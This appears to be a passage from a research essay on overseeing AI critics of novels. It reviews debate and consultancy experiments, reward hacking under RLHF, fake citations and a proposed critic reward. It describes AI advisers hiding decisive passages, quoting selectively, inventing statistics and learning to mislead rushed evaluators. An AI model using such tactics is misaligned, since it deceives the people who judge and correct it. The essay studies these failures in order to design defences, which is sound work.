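| Advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | People | | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | People | | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the 2023 experiment, debate helped only when people were the advisers. GPT-4 repeated itself and quoted less than half as much new text as people did. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). A year later, debate between AI advisers helped human judges. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current critic could deceive an evaluator.

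The 10-point advantage with human advisers is also not very precise. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, with a p-value of 0.04. The consultancies also began months after the debates. The similar result in 2024, from different judges and advisers, makes the advantage more convincing.

Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing the other side's evidence rather than from the arguing. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments.

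*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points the same way. It compares debate with "double consultancy", in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. An AI judge gave these percentages of right answers:

| Questions | One adviser | Two advisers who don't respond to each other | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
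| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Simply hearing from both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's 9-point advantage over one adviser on the easier questions, and a little over half of its advantage on the harder ones. Software that shows a judge the passages for and against each claim in a critique side by side could therefore provide much of debate's benefit without a debate.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. Three of these, including QuALITY, came with a text that only the advisers could read. Debate beat consultancy on these three sets taken together, and it beat having no adviser for every judge except the weakest model. But every judge did best when it could read the text itself. An AI model judging a dispute about a novel should probably get the whole book if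 it fits in the model's context window, but a human evaluator would need a working day to read it.

Newer experiments have mostly moved away from hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61% to 60%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the advisers, and debate helped the human judges. These advisers had an advantage because they were more capable than the judges, not because they could read a hidden text. Nobody seems to have repeated the hidden-story test with human judges and advisers as capable as current models.

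### How a consultant hides the decisive passage

Both research teams reviewed the cases that human judges got wrong. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge never saw the key evidence because the consultant arguing for the wrong answer had avoided quoting it. This contributed to 52% of the errors with human consultants (about 13 of 25) and 74% of the errors with GPT-4 Turbo. Only 14% of the GPT-4 Turbo errors involved a judge who trusted the consultant without any plausible evidence. The judges had usually seen real lines that seemed to support the wrong answer.

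Judges often suspected that something was missing and asked for it, but this seldom worked. Khan and colleagues explain that when a consultant produces no contrary passage, the judge can't tell whether the story contains none or the consultant is hiding it. An evaluator who asks the critic whether anything explains the sister's letter has the same problem, because the critic will answer no whether it overlooked chapter 22 or the novel really does have a plot hole.

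The amount of quoted text is not a reliable sign that a judge will be right either. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined, and revealed 5.8% of the story over a whole session, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges were wrong more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more evidence because they had no opponent to challenge them, while a debater's claim gained some credibility if the opponent failed to refute it.

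An honest critic can also mislead in this way. Kenton and colleagues also looked at "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes. The AI judges were about equally likely to believe the adviser whether it was right or wrong.

An automatic checker may not notice the problem even when it has the missing evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests AI judges that can label a claim as supported, refuted, short of evidence or conflicting. The judges are told that "conflicting" includes claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give. They used the two labels that don't take a side less often than they should have. The drowned-sister critique needs such a label, since each of its quotations is accurate.

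### The opposing critic cites chapter 22

The remedy is to ask another critic to argue that the claim is wrong. In the drowned-sister example, the original critic quotes the news of the drowning in chapter 3 and the letter in chapter 31. The opposing critic searches for anything that could explain the letter and quotes a line from chapter 22: "From the ferry she watched them drag the river for her body."

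The evaluator can now settle the matter quickly. Software confirms that the line is in the book. The original critic might object that "she" could be another woman, so the evaluator opens chapter 22 and reads the paragraph before the line, which names the sister. Reading the whole chapter would take only 12 minutes, but the evaluator would not have known to open it without the opposing critic.

This kind of claim suits an opposing critic particularly well, because a single passage is enough to refute it.

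The exchange can also turn a false criticism into a better one. The original critic could concede that the sister is alive but point out that her brother doesn't know it, and ask why the letter doesn't astonish him. That may be a real fault, and the evaluator can check it by reading chapter 31. But it is a much smaller fault than an incoherent plot, so the score of 4 out of 10 would need a new justification.

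The evaluator should let the original critic reply at least once before deciding. In the 2023 experiment, a quarter of the judges' wrong decisions came after only one round, before either adviser could answer the other. Long exchanges are probably unnecessary, since AI judges did no better with three rounds than with one in the tests by Kenton and colleagues.

It also means something if the opposing critic finds nothing. Suppose that an evaluator thinks a reported plot hole is as likely to be real as not, and that the opposing critic finds the explanation 80% of the time when the book has one. If it finds none, the chance that the plot hole is real rises from 50% to 83%:

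0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

If it finds 40% of such explanations, the chance rises to only 63%. Both figures assume that the evaluator never accepts a false explanation.

Real quotes will sometimes mislead judges, and an opposing critic can persuade them to reject a true criticism. In the tests with hidden texts, an adviser that could choose its answer chose the right one 88% of the time, and AI judges were more accurate overall without an opponent. The opponent helped them catch the adviser's mistakes but also made them doubt some of its right answers. When the adviser is right 88% of the time, an opponent improves overall accuracy only if judges gain more than seven percentage points on the wrong answers for each point they lose on the right ones.

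An opponent is more worthwhile when the critic is less reliable. In the longer stories in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, about seven in ten of the continuity errors that the best models reported were not real errors. At that rate, an opponent would be worthwhile even if it gained only half a point on the false reports for each point it lost on the true ones. An evaluator might therefore use opposing critics for alleged plot holes but not for claims that are easy to check, such as how many chapters end with a slammed door.

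### When the evidence is a long chain

The chapter 22 line almost settles the dispute by itself. In a subtler novel, the reader might have to infer that the sister is alive. Suppose she wears a ring with a chipped green stone on the night she disappears, and in chapter 22 a young woman in another town sells a ring with a chipped stone. The opposing critic has to convince the evaluator that it is the same ring, that the sister was still wearing it at the river, and that the seller is the sister and not someone who robbed her body. If the evaluator has a 90% chance of accepting each step, and the steps are independent, the whole argument succeeds 73% of the time, while an argument with ten such steps succeeds only 35% of the time.

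The original critic now has the easier job because it only needs to cast doubt on one step. It could say that a thief took the ring, and the evaluator might have to read several chapters to see why that is unlikely.

The QuALITY experiments give some evidence about such chains. Michael and colleagues used only questions that readers said required more than a sentence or two of context, and debate still helped. But in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong in the 2024 experiment, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% of them it depended on large inferences or guesses. Those stories took only about 20 minutes to read. Khan and colleagues call it an open question how well debate would work when advisers must use much more evidence.

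### Two critics that miss the same passage

An opposing critic can't quote a passage it has overlooked. If each critic has a 20% chance of missing chapter 22 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they are copies of the same model and always miss the same things, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the evaluator learns nothing from the opposing critic's failure to find an explanation.

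The experiments probably understate this danger, because an AI critiquing a new novel isn't given the right answer. In the 2024 experiment, one of the two AI debaters always had the right answer to defend, so it knew what to look for. It still chose poor quotations in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Often the story contained a line that would clearly have proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim.

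Letting the critics cooperate doesn't remove the problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI advisers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62% of the time with this method, compared with 49% after an ordinary debate. For the drowned sister, the exact point of disagreement would be whether she dies in chapter 3, which is a much better question for an evaluator than whether the plot works.

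But the test used only questions on which the advisers disagreed at first and at least one was right. The researchers call it an "agreement trap" when both advisers settle on a wrong answer, and assume the judge will then almost always accept that answer. Two critics that had both missed chapter 22 would start in this trap.

Using a different model as the opposing critic should help if it makes different mistakes. Different instructions should also help. The evaluator could tell the opposing critic to assume that the sister survived and find the best evidence that she did, instead of asking for its opinion of the claim. The evaluator could also test both critics on a familiar novel with a similar twist and see whether either finds the explanation.

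The side an opposing critic argues also determines which omissions it can correct. A critic defending the novel may quote merits the original critic left out, but it has no reason to mention further faults. If the original critic praised the novel, the evaluator needs an opponent that attacks it.

### How much each critic may quote

Limits on quotation stop critics from giving an evaluator too much text to read, but a limit that suits a short story may be too strict for a novel. The human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or about 175 words. The same number of words is 0.15% of a 120,000-word novel. Showing an evaluator 3.5% of the novel would take 4,200 words, or about 16 minutes of reading.

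A strict limit on quotation can favour the critic that is wrong. The two lines about the drowned sister total 111 characters, so they would fit easily within a debater's 250-character limit for one round. The line from chapter 22 would fit too. But if the opposing critic had to explain the ring, it might need to quote 100 words from each of six scenes, more than three times as much text as an average debate revealed.

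A better rule might limit how many passages each critic can cite and let the evaluator open any of them in full. Both sides would still have to choose their best evidence, but neither could hide the text around a quote. The evaluator would also depend less on the critics than the QuALITY judges did on their advisers, since those judges could see only the words the advisers quoted.

### Questions with no right answer

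Debate works in these experiments partly because the questions have answers. The researchers in the 2023 experiment used only questions on which all the readers with unlimited time had agreed, but the advisers still rated 10% of the supposed right answers as completely ambiguous and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. On ambiguous questions, the judge had to guess what the question's author had in mind.

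When critics disagree about a novel, there is no question writer whose intended answer the judge can try to guess. If one critic says that two pages are too few for the trial and another says that the short scene is shocking and effective, both may quote the trial accurately. The judge can choose the more convincing critic, but there is no right answer to check that choice against. The accuracy figures for debate therefore don't apply to such disputes.

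An opposing critic can still correct the facts behind an opinion. It might point out that the lawyers spend all of chapter 35 rehearsing their arguments, so the reader already knows what they will say in court. That might change the mind of an evaluator who thought the trial lacked setup. Another evaluator might read both chapters and still find the trial too short. An author deciding whether to rewrite the trial would probably find the passages that led to the disagreement more useful than a ruling on which critic won.

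## What happens when a critic is trained to win approval?

A developer can train a critic through reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same novel, a person or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the highest-scoring ones. If evaluators give high scores to critiques that look well supported, and seldom check the evidence, the critic will learn to write critiques that look well supported, whether or not they are. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores.

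In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations in just under 10% of the answers that had them. If an evaluator checked claims at that rate and recognised 70% of the false ones they checked, a false claim with convincing evidence would win approval 93% of the time. False claims may also be easier to produce than true ones, since a critic can allege a serious plot hole even in a novel that has none.

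Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for.

### How each safeguard changes the incentive

Suppose a claim earns one point if the evaluator accepts it, and leaving it out earns nothing. The evaluator checks a quarter of the claims at random, and a claim that fails the check costs five points instead of earning one. On average, a claim then earns

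1 − 0.25 × r × (1 + 5)

where r is the chance that the evaluator rejects the claim after checking it. Suppose that an evaluator who reads the text around a quotation rejects 70% of misreadings, 5% of selectively quoted claims and, by mistake, 10% of true claims. With an opposing critic's help, the evaluator rejects 70% of the selectively quoted claims but also 20% of the true ones. These percentages are only illustrations.

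| Safeguards | True claim | Invented quotation | Misreading | Selective quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbatim check of every quotation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Also reading around the quotations of random claims | 0.85 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.93 |
| Also an opposing critic for those random claims | 0.70 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The verbatim check removes the reward for invented quotations, but a critic that used to invent them can get just as much reward by misreading real ones. It can still invent events in its summaries. In the third row, selective quotation is rewarded more than telling the truth because the evaluator rejects true claims more often.

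A bigger penalty would not solve this problem, because the critic would give up true claims before selectively quoted ones. True claims would stop benefiting the critic once the penalty reached 39 points, while selectively quoted ones would benefit it until the penalty reached 79. The evaluator has to get better at recognising selective quotation, which is why the opposing critic makes such a difference in the last row.

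### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether language models invent sources in the pattern expected from reward hacking. Naboulsi preregistered the study, recording the predictions and planned analyses before querying any model. It used 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third concerned things that don't exist, so any source cited for them would be fake.

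Twelve versions of open-weight models answered every question. They came from three families, each with a version from four stages of training:

- The base model, which has learned only to predict text.
- The model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.
- The model after preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between answers.
- The final release.

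In models from the three later stages, the share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 34% with a neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for citations. The share was 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. In base models, the share fell from 9% to 1% when asked for citations, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything.

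Naboulsi later added three more models, and the rise in the later stages was almost the same, from 35% to 75%. But one of the new models, a base model, also invented more sources when asked for citations.

The main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi had expected later stages of training to increase fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a model may invent a source because it can't recall the real one. The share of answers with fake citations on those questions rose from 5% in base models to 57% in final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and the increase was slightly larger for well-known sources.

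Most of the increase had also happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. This weakens the reward-hacking explanation, because at that stage a model learns by copying examples rather than by earning rewards. Naboulsi points out that the models may have been following instructions, since a model trained to do as it is told will supply sources on request, whether or not it can recall any. The study didn't change the reward during training, so Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

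In a second experiment, Naboulsi tested what a careless evaluator would reward by training a simple model to compare answers using surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible, but not whether the sources existed. This evaluator chose the final release's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance, so it was mostly rewarding the number of citations. Evaluators impressed by many quotations would similarly teach a critic to add more of them.

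The study doesn't measure how often real sources are cited for claims they don't support, which is the evidence a critic of novels would need most. Naboulsi had planned to count these cases, but the AI judge that assessed the citations never used that category, so the results cover only sources that don't exist. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, without a second checker, and found that the automatic process had caught 78% of the fake ones.

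Software can detect invented quotations from a novel much more reliably because it has the whole book, whereas Naboulsi's AI judge had to search the web, where some publishers' sites blocked it.

Changing the prompt may also help. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. A critic could similarly be told that admitting it can't find a good quotation for a claim is better than giving a bad one.

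### Learning to convince hurried readers

An older experiment measured how training a model for approval affected human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model takes the place of human raters. They tried one reward model based on ratings of arguments about QuALITY stories and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

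They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators could open the story but had only three minutes, enough to read about 780 words at Brysbaert's average speed, or roughly a sixth of a 5,000-word story. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

| | Story ratings: before training | Story ratings: after | Chatbot ratings: before training | Chatbot ratings: after |
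|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41% | 65% | 47% | 70% |
| All judgements that were wrong | 43% | 59% | 41% | 48% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 points with the first reward model and 9 with the second, but the answers were hardly ever more accurate.

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its later inventions were more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also picked real fragments of the text that favoured the wrong answer, and evaluators found this selective quotation hard to detect even when they looked at the source. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy way to spot a bad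 argument.

Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check might miss the problem, because they can be misled like anyone else. In the payoff table, random checks deter misreadings only because the evaluator recognises 70% of them. If training makes misreadings harder to recognise, the same checks will deter fewer.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on these results and found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge an argument only by how it sounded. The main model saw so little of each story that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text it was given. Without the necessary information, it could improve its score only by becoming more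 persuasive.

The three researchers repeated the training with the chatbot reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking.

They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the newer model or another change must have mattered too. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They also repeated only one of the paper's three training setups and didn't repeat the human study. They still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

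Wen and colleagues responded that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. A careful developer would not train a model this way, but the setup does resemble an evaluator scoring critiques of a novel without opening it. A critic that has read the whole book would at least have true claims to offer, which most of the answers in this experiment did not.

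Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for correct answers. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that spending money on a more accurate reward may do more good than spending it on catching a misleading critic later.

### Training a model to give feedback on stories

Stahl and colleagues trained models to criticise stories, using reward models that could read the story along with the feedback. The reward was the average of three scores:

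- **Priority:** whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem.
- **Specificity:** whether it is tailored to this story.
- **Actionability:** whether following it would improve the story.

The scores came from three small models trained on human ratings that Rashkin and colleagues had collected. For each story, the critic wrote eight pieces of feedback, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight.

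None of the three scores directly measures whether the feedback is true. The specificity question that the original raters answered also covered whether the feedback was valid, which provides an indirect check. Stahl and colleagues list the lack of a dedicated accuracy check as a limitation.

Five people with experience in writing or editing then rated 600 pieces of feedback on a scale of 1 to 5. The table compares their ratings with the reward model's priority scores. Those scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three story collections.

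| Model | Priority: reward model | Priority: people | Constructiveness: people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B before training | 0.67 | 4.23 | 3.55 |
| Gemma trained on all three scores | 0.87 | 4.24 | 3.69 |
| Gemma trained on actionability alone | 0.83 | 4.45 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 3.61 | 3.19 |

Training improved people's overall opinion of the feedback. But training on all three scores raised the reward model's priority score by 0.20, while people saw almost no change. They thought the model trained on actionability alone was better at finding the biggest problem, although the reward model ranked it lower. The model trained on all three scores had probably learned partly to exploit the reward model. But the raters often disagreed with each other (their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect), so these results suggest reward hacking but don't prove it.

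Stahl and colleagues argue that completely wrong suggestions were rare, because only 2.8% of their trained model's feedback received the lowest rating for overall quality. This is weak evidence, since the raters scored how useful the feedback was, not whether each statement was true. The stories were at least short enough for them to read. Someone rating feedback on a novel could easily give a high score to a clear, practical suggestion for fixing a plot hole that doesn't exist.

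### Debate as a source of reward

An opposing critic could help catch such mistakes before they earn a reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a similar idea on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

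The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Points gained from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
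| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check them. Among its correct verdicts that were reviewed, it had verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An opposing critic can therefore make a judge less careful, and a judge of critiques should have to open the passages both sides cite.

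In the three successful pairings, debate cut the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. This matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so one objection to each critique may be enough when scoring thousands of them. Someone deciding about a single novel should still let the original critic reply.

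Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the judgements and didn't train a model on them. Software could also verify every solution in their study, which isn't possible for most criticisms of a novel. They hypothesise that debate might help with writing that is inconsistent across sections.

### A possible reward for a critic

The reward below is a construction from these results, and nobody seems to have trained a critic on it. The critic may make at most ten claims, which stops it from earning points with a long list of trivial ones. Each claim earns

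importance × verbatim accuracy × support

- **Importance** runs from 0 to 3. A judge sets it without knowing whether the claim is true, by asking how much it would matter if it were.
- **Verbatim accuracy** is 1 if software finds every quotation in the book, and 0 otherwise.
- **Support** is 1 if the quotations and the text around them establish the whole claim, 0.5 if they establish part of it, and 0 if they establish none.

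After the critic finishes, software picks a quarter of the claims at random. For each, an opposing critic searches the book for contrary evidence, and a human evaluator reads what it finds. If the evaluator rejects the claim, the first critic loses points equal to five times the claim's importance instead of earning any.

Suppose the critic claims that the drowned sister's letter is a contradiction (importance 3), that 26 chapters end with a slammed door (2) and that the brother's eyes change colour (1). If all three claims pass the automatic checks, the critique earns 6 points. If the evaluator checks the first claim and the opposing critic finds evidence against it in chapter 22, that claim scores −15 instead of 3, and the total falls to −12. With the percentages from the payoff table, the false claim would lose an average of 0.15 points, so the critic would do slightly better to leave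 it out. If the evaluator only read around the quotations, the false claim would earn an average of 2.8 points.

The evidence is much better for some parts of this reward than for others:

| Part | Evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim accuracy | Software can check it exactly, and GopherCite's developers used similar rules in training | Whether the critic moves on to misreading |
| Support | GopherCite learned from people's ratings of support | Whether an AI judge can rate support in a novel without the critic learning to fool it |
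| Importance | Stahl and colleagues trained on a similar score | Whether a higher score means a more important fault |
| Random checks with a penalty | Only the arithmetic of deterrence | Whether rare, large penalties teach a critic to be honest |

Importance is probably the weakest part, since the priority score in the experiment by Stahl and colleagues went up without people noticing an improvement.

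The random checks would also take a lot of human time. If training needed 100,000 critiques and a person spent 12 minutes on each, the checking would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. People could check a small random share of the critiques and leave the rest to an AI judge, but then the critic would mostly learn to satisfy that judge.

The critic loses no reward for faults it never mentions. The penalty may even make omissions more common, because a cautious critic can avoid it by reporting easily checked details, such as an eye colour or a slammed door, and leaving out serious criticisms it is unsure of. Developers could add points for finding planted errors, but that would mainly teach the critic to find contradictions, which are the easiest errors to plant.

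A developer who tried this reward would need a test that isn't used in training. At several points during training, people who had read a few novels in full could judge every claim the critic makes about those novels. If the reward keeps rising while the share of true claims stays flat or falls, the critic is learning to win approval without becoming more accurate, and the developer should stop training and change the reward.
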